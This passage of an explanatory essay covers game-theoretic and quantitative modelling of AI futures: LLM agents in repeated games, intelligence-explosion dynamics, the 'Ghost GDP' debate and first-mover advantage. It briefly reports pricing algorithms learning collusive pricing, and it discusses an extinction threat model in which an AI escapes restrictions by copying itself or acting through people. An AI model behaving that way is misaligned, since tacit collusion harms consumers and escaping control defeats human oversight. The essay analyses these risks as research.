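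Fast change can therefore make an equilibrium forecast wrong even if all its claims about technology are true. A modeller can still separate the technology from the response by adding the speed of response as another assumption and following the path year by year. Korinek and colleagues did something similar when they varied how quickly wages adjust. But the speed is hard to choose. Lucas's warning about patterns of past behaviour applies to how fast firms adjusted to computers, because AI may change how quickly firms can reorganise.

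### When almost anything is an equilibrium

Another objection is that there may be too many equilibria. The *folk theorem* in game theory concerns games that people play repeatedly with no fixed end. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future and can see what the others have done, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as everyone gets more on average than the others could force them down to.

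In Ada and Ben's original game, without a watchman, both raid and each gets 1. Suppose instead that they play every year, and each year the game has probability *q* of continuing to the next. Both plan to hold back until somebody raids, and then to raid forever. If Ada sticks to the plan, she expects 3/(1 − *q*) in total. If she raids now, she gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, for an expected total of 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *q* is one third or more.

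But peace is only one possible equilibrium. Both raiding every year is always another. If *q* is close to 1, they can also sustain an arrangement in which Ben lets Ada raid him every second year and neither raids otherwise. She then averages 3.5 and he averages 1.5, which he accepts because he would get only 1 if the arrangement collapsed. The same weapons and preferences can therefore lead to peace, tribute or permanent conflict.

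This is a serious problem for predicting a single outcome, but the primitives still rule some outcomes out. Ben will never accept an average below 1, because he can always get at least that much by raiding. If *q* falls below one third, no threat can keep both of them holding back every year. A new weapon that made one side likely to win for good soon could therefore end the peace, even if it didn't change the payoffs in an ordinary year.

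Some evidence also suggests that these primitives influence which equilibrium people reach. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kasberger and colleagues varied the reward for cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the chance that the game would continue. The same economic factors governed cooperation among people and among learning algorithms, although the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky.

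The folk theorem is another reason to separate the two kinds of claim, because it shows that we may be able to predict very little from a description of the weapons. To forecast what the players will do, we also need evidence about what they expect of each other, such as their past dealings or an agreement they have both signed. The theorem is less useful if one player can end the game with a single move, because nobody will be left to punish that player.

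### AI systems as players

So far it hasn't mattered much who the players are. But companies are starting to use AI agents to set prices, bargain and buy things, and these agents may behave differently from people in the same position.

Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models made choices like those of a textbook economic agent, and others in which the models' bargaining broadly matched a standard theory. But they cite other research that casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences. They also report that pricing algorithms, working independently, have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in laboratories and in real markets. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying new prices too early to find that undercutting a rival would be profitable.

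Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. The models behaved alike when they needed to coordinate or outthink an opponent, but when they could cooperate or cheat, the rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In standard theory, a selfish player who knows which round is last has no reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

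*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents that tended to maximise the group's total winnings instead of playing towards a Nash equilibrium. They were instructed to maximise their own winnings over several rounds, but were also told that one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

Equilibrium analysis may still apply, because the models, like Osborne's human subjects, may have preferences about the other player's winnings. We could measure those preferences and use them as the primitive. But a measurement from last spring may not describe the agents that companies use today. Affonso found that these tendencies shift unpredictably from one version of a model to the next and do not follow from its scores on capability tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, extra information in the prompt can also sway them fairly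 easily.

An agent's tendencies also depend partly on what people choose. Suppose two people send AI agents to divide $100, and each can set the smallest share their agent will accept. An agent that insists on $60 does well against a flexible one, but two agents that both insist on $60 never reach a deal. Hadfield and Koh warn that competition to design tougher agents could destroy the gains the agents were supposed to share. A modeller should therefore take what training can produce as given and work out which agents people would use.

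AI agents may also be able to do things in a game that people can't, such as reading each other's code. Suppose Ada and Ben play the original game once, and each hands the decision to a program that can read the other's program. Ada's program holds back if Ben's is identical to it and raids otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both hold back and each gets 3. If he submits one that always raids, Ada's program raids too, and he gets 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so peace is an equilibrium in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Hadfield and Koh trace this idea, called program equilibrium, to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

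The weapons and payoffs are unchanged, but the players have different information and different moves open to them, and both are primitives of the game. Someone who modelled the programs as two farmers would wrongly conclude that peace was impossible. The mistake would be in the description of the game, so a better description can correct it.

### Models too complicated to solve

The remaining objection is that a sufficiently careful description may be impossible to analyse. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They ask what a model would need to contain to test the usual argument for this hypothesis, but don't say whether the hypothesis is true.

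They explain the method with a rocket example. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob objects that it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model could be wrong about many things and still test Bob's objection, but it would have to include the Moon's motion. Similarly, a model would have to meet several conditions to test the argument about AI.

| What the model needs | Why |
|---|---|
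| Ideas such as "human" and "harm" must not be basic building blocks | The argument says that such ideas are hard to specify |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | The argument says that it would do so to get resources |
| Humans can go extinct | Otherwise the model assumes the answer |
| The AI has some way around restrictions, such as copying itself or acting through people | The argument says that restrictions would fail |

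The model must also be a serious attempt to describe reality. To prove things with it, experts must be able to work out the AI's best or nearly best strategy for each goal. Kovarik and colleagues think these demands conflict, because each condition in the table makes the model more complicated. Experiments may not help either, since a direct test would require building the dangerous system. They conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

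For example, the apples-and-loaves model from an earlier section includes killing everyone as one of its building blocks. This makes the theorem easy to prove, but we cannot use the model to decide whether an AI with a badly specified goal would find a way to kill everyone. For that, we would need a model that includes buildings, computers, armies and much else that the AI might use.

More careful primitives do not answer this objection, because they make the model unmanageable. Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into smaller ones that simpler models can handle. Researchers could separately study whether training produces systems that pursue goals to the extreme, whether such systems could escape restrictions, and whether they would rather fight or make a deal. The hypothesis also concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, and real systems may never come close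 to having such power.

Splitting the question into technology and choices works well if the answers don't depend much on one another, but here they probably do. An AI that can copy itself onto other computers has less to lose from a fight, and one that expects to be offered a good deal has less reason to escape. We can still identify which premises are about technology and which are about choices, and look for evidence on each. But we may not be able to derive the conclusion from them, so a probability of extinction will have to rest partly on judgement about how the premises affect one another.

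## How can an argument about AI futures be written down and checked?

A forecast about AI may have to rest partly on judgement, but readers can see where the judgement comes in only if the forecaster writes down each assumption separately. No single source sets out a full procedure for this, so the one below combines ideas from several, with the source given at each step.

1. List the actors and the options open to each. Osborne's textbook definition of a game starts the same way.
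2. State each technological primitive with a quantity and a date, such as "by 2029, an AI system can do a month of a programmer's work for $100". The demand for concrete definitions comes from Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), and the date is an addition.
3. State the institutional assumptions and what each actor wants. Hurwicz's work is the source for keeping institutions apart from technology and preferences.
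4. Derive the outcome, checking that it is a Nash equilibrium.
5. Look for other equilibria, as game theorists routinely do.
6. Change one primitive at a time and derive the outcome again, as in economists' comparative statics.
7. Say what observation would refute each line. This step and the order of the list are a synthesis, though the sceptics and worriers in the Forecasting Research Institute's study looked for something similar when they chose questions that might change their minds.

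### Checking claims about technology

Tests of today's AI systems can't show what AI will make possible in 2035. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Her prediction combines a claim about how capable AI will become with a claim about how hard these technologies are to build. According to Epoch AI, people have given the first claim a lot of thought but the second almost none.

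Its proposal has three steps. A researcher picks one technology and defines it concretely, states assumptions about the AI (how many systems there are, how fast they work, what machinery they control), and then estimates how much time or what resources those systems would need. Suppose a new kind of reactor requires ten years of design work at human speed and two years of tests that nobody can speed up. AI systems that design ten times as fast would cut the total from twelve years to three, and systems that design 100 times as fast would cut it to 2.1. Any further speedup would save only a few more weeks, so a forecaster should study the tests instead.

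Engineers have made successful forecasts of this type without any AI in them. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to argue that liquid fuels could get a rocket there and gunpowder could not:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(weight with fuel / weight without fuel)

Without gravity or air resistance, a rocket that must reach 8 kilometres per second would have to weigh about 7 times as much with fuel as without it if its exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, and almost 3,000 times as much if the exhaust leaves at 1 kilometre per second. Arthur C. Clarke similarly described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits to choosing examples that suit its case, and a list of failed attempts might be much less encouraging.

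Damon Binder's study of solar power may be the only public example that adds explicit assumptions about AI. Binder designed a minimal system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks. The result concerns what robots could do, so it doesn't show whether landowners and governments would let them cover the land with panels.

Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that we can model something weaker. For example, if a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This reasoning is better for showing that something is possible than for showing that it is impossible, because a smarter system might find a method that the experts would miss.

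### The mathematics of an intelligence explosion

The same care is necessary with claims about how fast AI itself will improve. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same, and progress keeps speeding up. A common model is

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

where *A* is capability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If *r* is even slightly above 1, it reaches infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but the model might describe part of the path.

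According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), this model leaves out the *generation time*, which is how long one loop takes, from an AI system to its improved successor. Each loop takes some time and adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity by a definite date requires completing infinitely many loops before then. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for all the loops to fit.

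Ray Solomonoff's model from 1985 shows how this could happen. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. If no factory can produce a new generation of chips in less than six months, however, computers are only 16 times as fast after four years and about 65,000 times as fast after ten. That is still a huge change, but a very different forecast from infinite speed.

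A short run of data can't distinguish these cases. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but that pattern could continue forever without capability reaching infinity. Measurements are also too rough to distinguish cases near the borderline. A better prediction to write down would be "the time from one model to its improved successor will fall from six months to one month by 2028", because AI companies could report that figure. The paper suggests that governments might require them to.

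The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete. It could in principle become infinite if a system did every task of the tested kinds without error, but that system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity.

### Checking claims about outcomes

Solving a model shows whether an outcome follows from its assumptions, and sometimes reveals outcomes that earlier work missed. For example, Roussel and colleagues identify two strategic situations that Armstrong and colleagues had not found in 2013, one in which pausing and racing are both stable and one in which the two states make different choices. Even if we know that a race can happen, we still have to work out which situation we are in.

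Historical cases can test whether people behave as a model assumes. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. A large military advantage therefore doesn't always result in conquest, though the early American arsenal was small and may not have been enough to win. Experimental games can vary one condition at a time, which historians can't do, but the players have little at stake.

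### Do the accounts balance?

An argument can also fail before anyone collects evidence, if its parts contradict each other. Critics said this of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario that the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published in February 2026. The scenario is a fictional memo from June 2028, when AI agents have replaced many office workers, who have cut their spending. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the American stock market has fallen by 38% from its peak in October 2026. The memo popularised the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the scenario had partly caused that week's fall in share prices.

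The critics appealed to an accounting identity, an equation that is true by definition:

output = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Every dollar of output is also a dollar of income for somebody. In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), Brian Albrecht points out that if a cluster of chips does the work of 10,000 people, the money goes to the cluster's owners, who spend it or save it, and savings finance investment. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, objects that measured output can't rise while total spending collapses.

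Taken literally, "Ghost GDP" does break the identity, but the scenario doesn't depend on the phrase. In the memo, strong growth comes first and the worst unemployment comes later. The identity holds in both booms and slumps, so an economy can go from one to the other without breaking it, and we can't use it to predict which one to expect. Citadel Securities lists conditions under which AI could cause a lasting slump, including almost complete replacement of workers, no response from government and very little new investment.

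The strongest defence is the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), in which automation causes a slump and the accounts balance. In the paper's example, the economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend all their income, while owners like to accumulate wealth. AI then raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43%, and the economy could eventually produce 110.

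Suppose the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged. In the model, owners then still want to spend only 40 on consumption and new equipment. Because they receive 43% of output, output has to settle at 93, where their share equals 40. Workers receive the other 53 and spend it, so total spending is also 93. Output is 7% lower than before, workers' income is 12% lower and many people have lost their jobs. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output gradually rises to 110 with the same technology. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump, and they warn that interest rates alone may not be enough to prevent one.

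Alex Imas had asked the same question a little earlier in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, using a parable about an island. Its 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, until machines take over both jobs. The machines could produce 10,000 units of food a day, but the workers have no income and the owners want only 200 units in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

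In the numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. People also spend 38 in total whatever their income. With 60% of income going to workers, output is

38 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 100

Imas then cuts the workers' share to 5%. Because goods are cheaper, the spending that doesn't depend on income rises from 38 to 40, but output still falls to 52. If cheap goods and new inventions doubled that spending from 38 to 76, output would fall by less than 1%. The large fall therefore depends on people having almost everything they want. Tyler Cowen denies that they would in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), because he expects rapid progress in AI to create "incredible things you can spend your money on". Imas also thinks the conditions for shrinking output are probably too extreme to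 occur, partly because governments would respond.

One reader defended the memo online as a warning about an unlikely disaster, arguing that even if there is a 95% chance that the central bank responds well, there is still a 5% chance that it doesn't. This is a fair defence of publishing the scenario, but it gives no reason to choose 5% over 0.5%. Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* makes the more basic complaint that the memo contains no explicit model, so readers can't see why the economy crashes.

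Some of the memo's statements were easy to check because they had dates. It put the first wave of layoffs in early 2026. According to Citadel Securities, job postings for software engineers were 11% higher at that time than a year before. That counts against the memo's timing, but not against a later slump.

A forecast of stagnant wages during a boom would be much easier to defend than a forecast of a crash. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause" of early industrial Britain, when output per person rose while wages stood still. Total income still matched output, because the gains went to profits.

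### Does the first developer of superintelligence win?

The claim that the first developer of superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage* can illustrate the whole procedure. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for a level of technology sufficient for what the Lowy Institute quotes as "complete world domination". Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner used the heading "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage" in *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness. The claim is a mixed premise because being first is an engineering achievement, while dominating everyone else depends on how they respond.

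The actors are a leading state, a rival and some other countries. The leader can attack, make demands or share its technology. The rival can try to catch up, copy the leader's AI, bargain, sabotage the project or form an alliance.

The technological primitives are the length of the lead and the speed of progress. Suppose that on the day the leader builds superintelligence, the rival is six months behind, and capability doubles every two months for both. The leader's advantage is then

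ratio of capabilities = 2^(lead / doubling time) = 2^(6/2) = 8

If the rival steals or imitates the leader's work and cuts the lead to two months, the ratio is 2.

A doubling every two months is fast, since it multiplies capability by 64 in a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year, or doubles about every 3.6 months. Effective compute isn't the same as capability, so the comparison is rough.

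| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 months | 8 | 2 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4 |
| Half a month | 4,096 | 16 |

If progress became fast enough, even a rival that copied everything within two months would be far behind. This is why an intelligence explosion makes it more likely that the winner takes all. But if the leader's capability levelled off, the rival would catch up within months.

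The ratio also depends on the measure. Chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in strength. A player with 8 times the strength of another has 8 to 1 odds of beating them and a rating about 360 points higher. Anyone who says that one AI is "eight times as capable" as another should therefore explain what it can do that the other can't.

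To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would need a capability such as finding all of that power's missile submarines at once. Epoch AI's method applies well here. Suppose that even the best AI would need eighteen months to design, build and install enough sensors. The rival would reach the same level of AI after six months, leaving it a year to make its submarines harder to find. Theft would give it longer. *Against racing to AGI* cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that states are rather unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly.

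The length of the lead depends partly on institutions. *Against racing to AGI* also reports that current security can't stop a determined state from stealing a model, but a government could pay for better security or require it by law. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic treats America's lead over China as something policy can preserve or waste, mainly by making it harder or easier for China to catch up. A forecaster who writes "the lead is six months" has therefore assumed something about policy.

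### What the rivals can do about it

The simple contest from the discussion of attack and defence can quantify the rival's responses. Suppose each side's chance of winning a confrontation equals its share of the total capability, and allies' capabilities add up. These are strong assumptions, and they probably overstate the strength of alliances, since armies and computer systems from different countries seldom work together perfectly.

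| The rival's response | Leader's capability relative to its opponents | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 89% |
| Copies the leader's work, cutting the lead to two months | 2 | 67% |
| Sabotages the project, delaying it by three months | 2.8 | 74% |
| Allies with two countries as capable as itself | 2.7 | 73% |
| Copies, and allies with one country that does the same | 1 | 50% |

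The leader can respond too. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) considers when a leader can turn an early lead into lasting economic dominance by using its AI throughout the economy and reinvesting the gains. Suppose the leader starts with a ratio of 8 and, through reinvestment, doubles its capability every month and a half, while the rival's still doubles every two months. After a year, the ratio is 32. If the two doubling times are swapped, the ratio falls to 2. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at much lower cost. The release was evidence that rivals can catch up in capability, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that they might still not catch up economically.

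The two sides can also bargain. Suppose the stakes are worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. By Fearon's reasoning, a leader with an 89% chance of winning can expect between 79 and 99 from a deal that both sides prefer to war. After the rival copies the leader's work, that range falls to between 57 and 77. If the rival could still respond to an attack by destroying the leader's cities, a loss of 150, the leader would lose more than it gained even from a war it was certain to win. The rival could then refuse the leader's demands, so a ratio of 8 wouldn't amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

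There is more than one possible equilibrium. In one, the rival expects a share of the benefits and may have no reason to sabotage the project, so the leader feels safe and may be willing to share. In another, the rival expects the leader to dominate it and may attack early, so the leader expects an attack and has good reason to keep everything for itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of being overtaken could destabilise relations between states in this second way.

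| Line in the argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The rival is six months behind | Independent tests show the rival matching what the leader had two months earlier. |
| Capability doubles every two months | It grows much less than 64-fold in a year, on a measure that the forecaster chose beforehand. |
| The rival can't copy the leader's work | A state steals a leading model, or repeatedly matches new ones within weeks. |
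| The leader can turn its lead into military power in time | A detailed engineering study finds that the necessary factories or sensors would take longer than the lead lasts. |
| The rival can't deter the leader or find allies | The rival's nuclear forces remain safe, or other countries agree to pool their chips and models with it. |

Some conclusions hold under all these changes. The first developer will have better AI than anyone else for a time, and its rivals will have reason to act before then. The first developer will usually be able to get a better deal than it otherwise could, unless its rivals combine against it. But complete domination requires a lead that is long compared with the doubling time, security that keeps out foreign spies, weapons that can be built before the lead runs out, and a way to disarm nuclear rivals. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* rightly separates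 the claim that AI could give one superpower such an advantage from the other premises in the argument for racing. Someone could accept that claim and still expect the first developer to fall short of domination.

### When is prose enough?

The main drawback of this procedure is the time it takes. Listing the actors and assumptions may take an afternoon, but solving a model can take months, and a serious study of how to build one technology may take even longer. Epoch AI suggests that more than a handful of people should do this work, but not that everyone should.

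Numbers can also give a false impression of knowledge. The 89% above comes from an invented lead, an invented doubling time and a crude formula for winning wars. It is useful for comparing the rival's responses, but it would be a mistake to present it in a briefing as the probability of American victory. Some considerations, such as a government's sense of honour, are hard to express as numbers, so a modeller may leave them out even if they matter most.

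Prose is enough to draw attention to a possibility. Citrini's memo got investors to think about what happens to mortgages when well-paid people lose their jobs, and an equation would probably have reached fewer of them. Prose is also enough when nobody's response affects the conclusion, or when the conclusion holds for any plausible numbers. For example, we don't need to model a war if the weapon would take ten years to build and the lead is only six months.

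A model is worth building when two effects push in opposite directions. Automation encourages spending by making goods cheaper but discourages it by taking away wages, and a verbal argument, however careful, can't show which effect is larger. Imas writes that it would have been difficult to argue against the story of the island without a model, because the intuition behind it is so strong.
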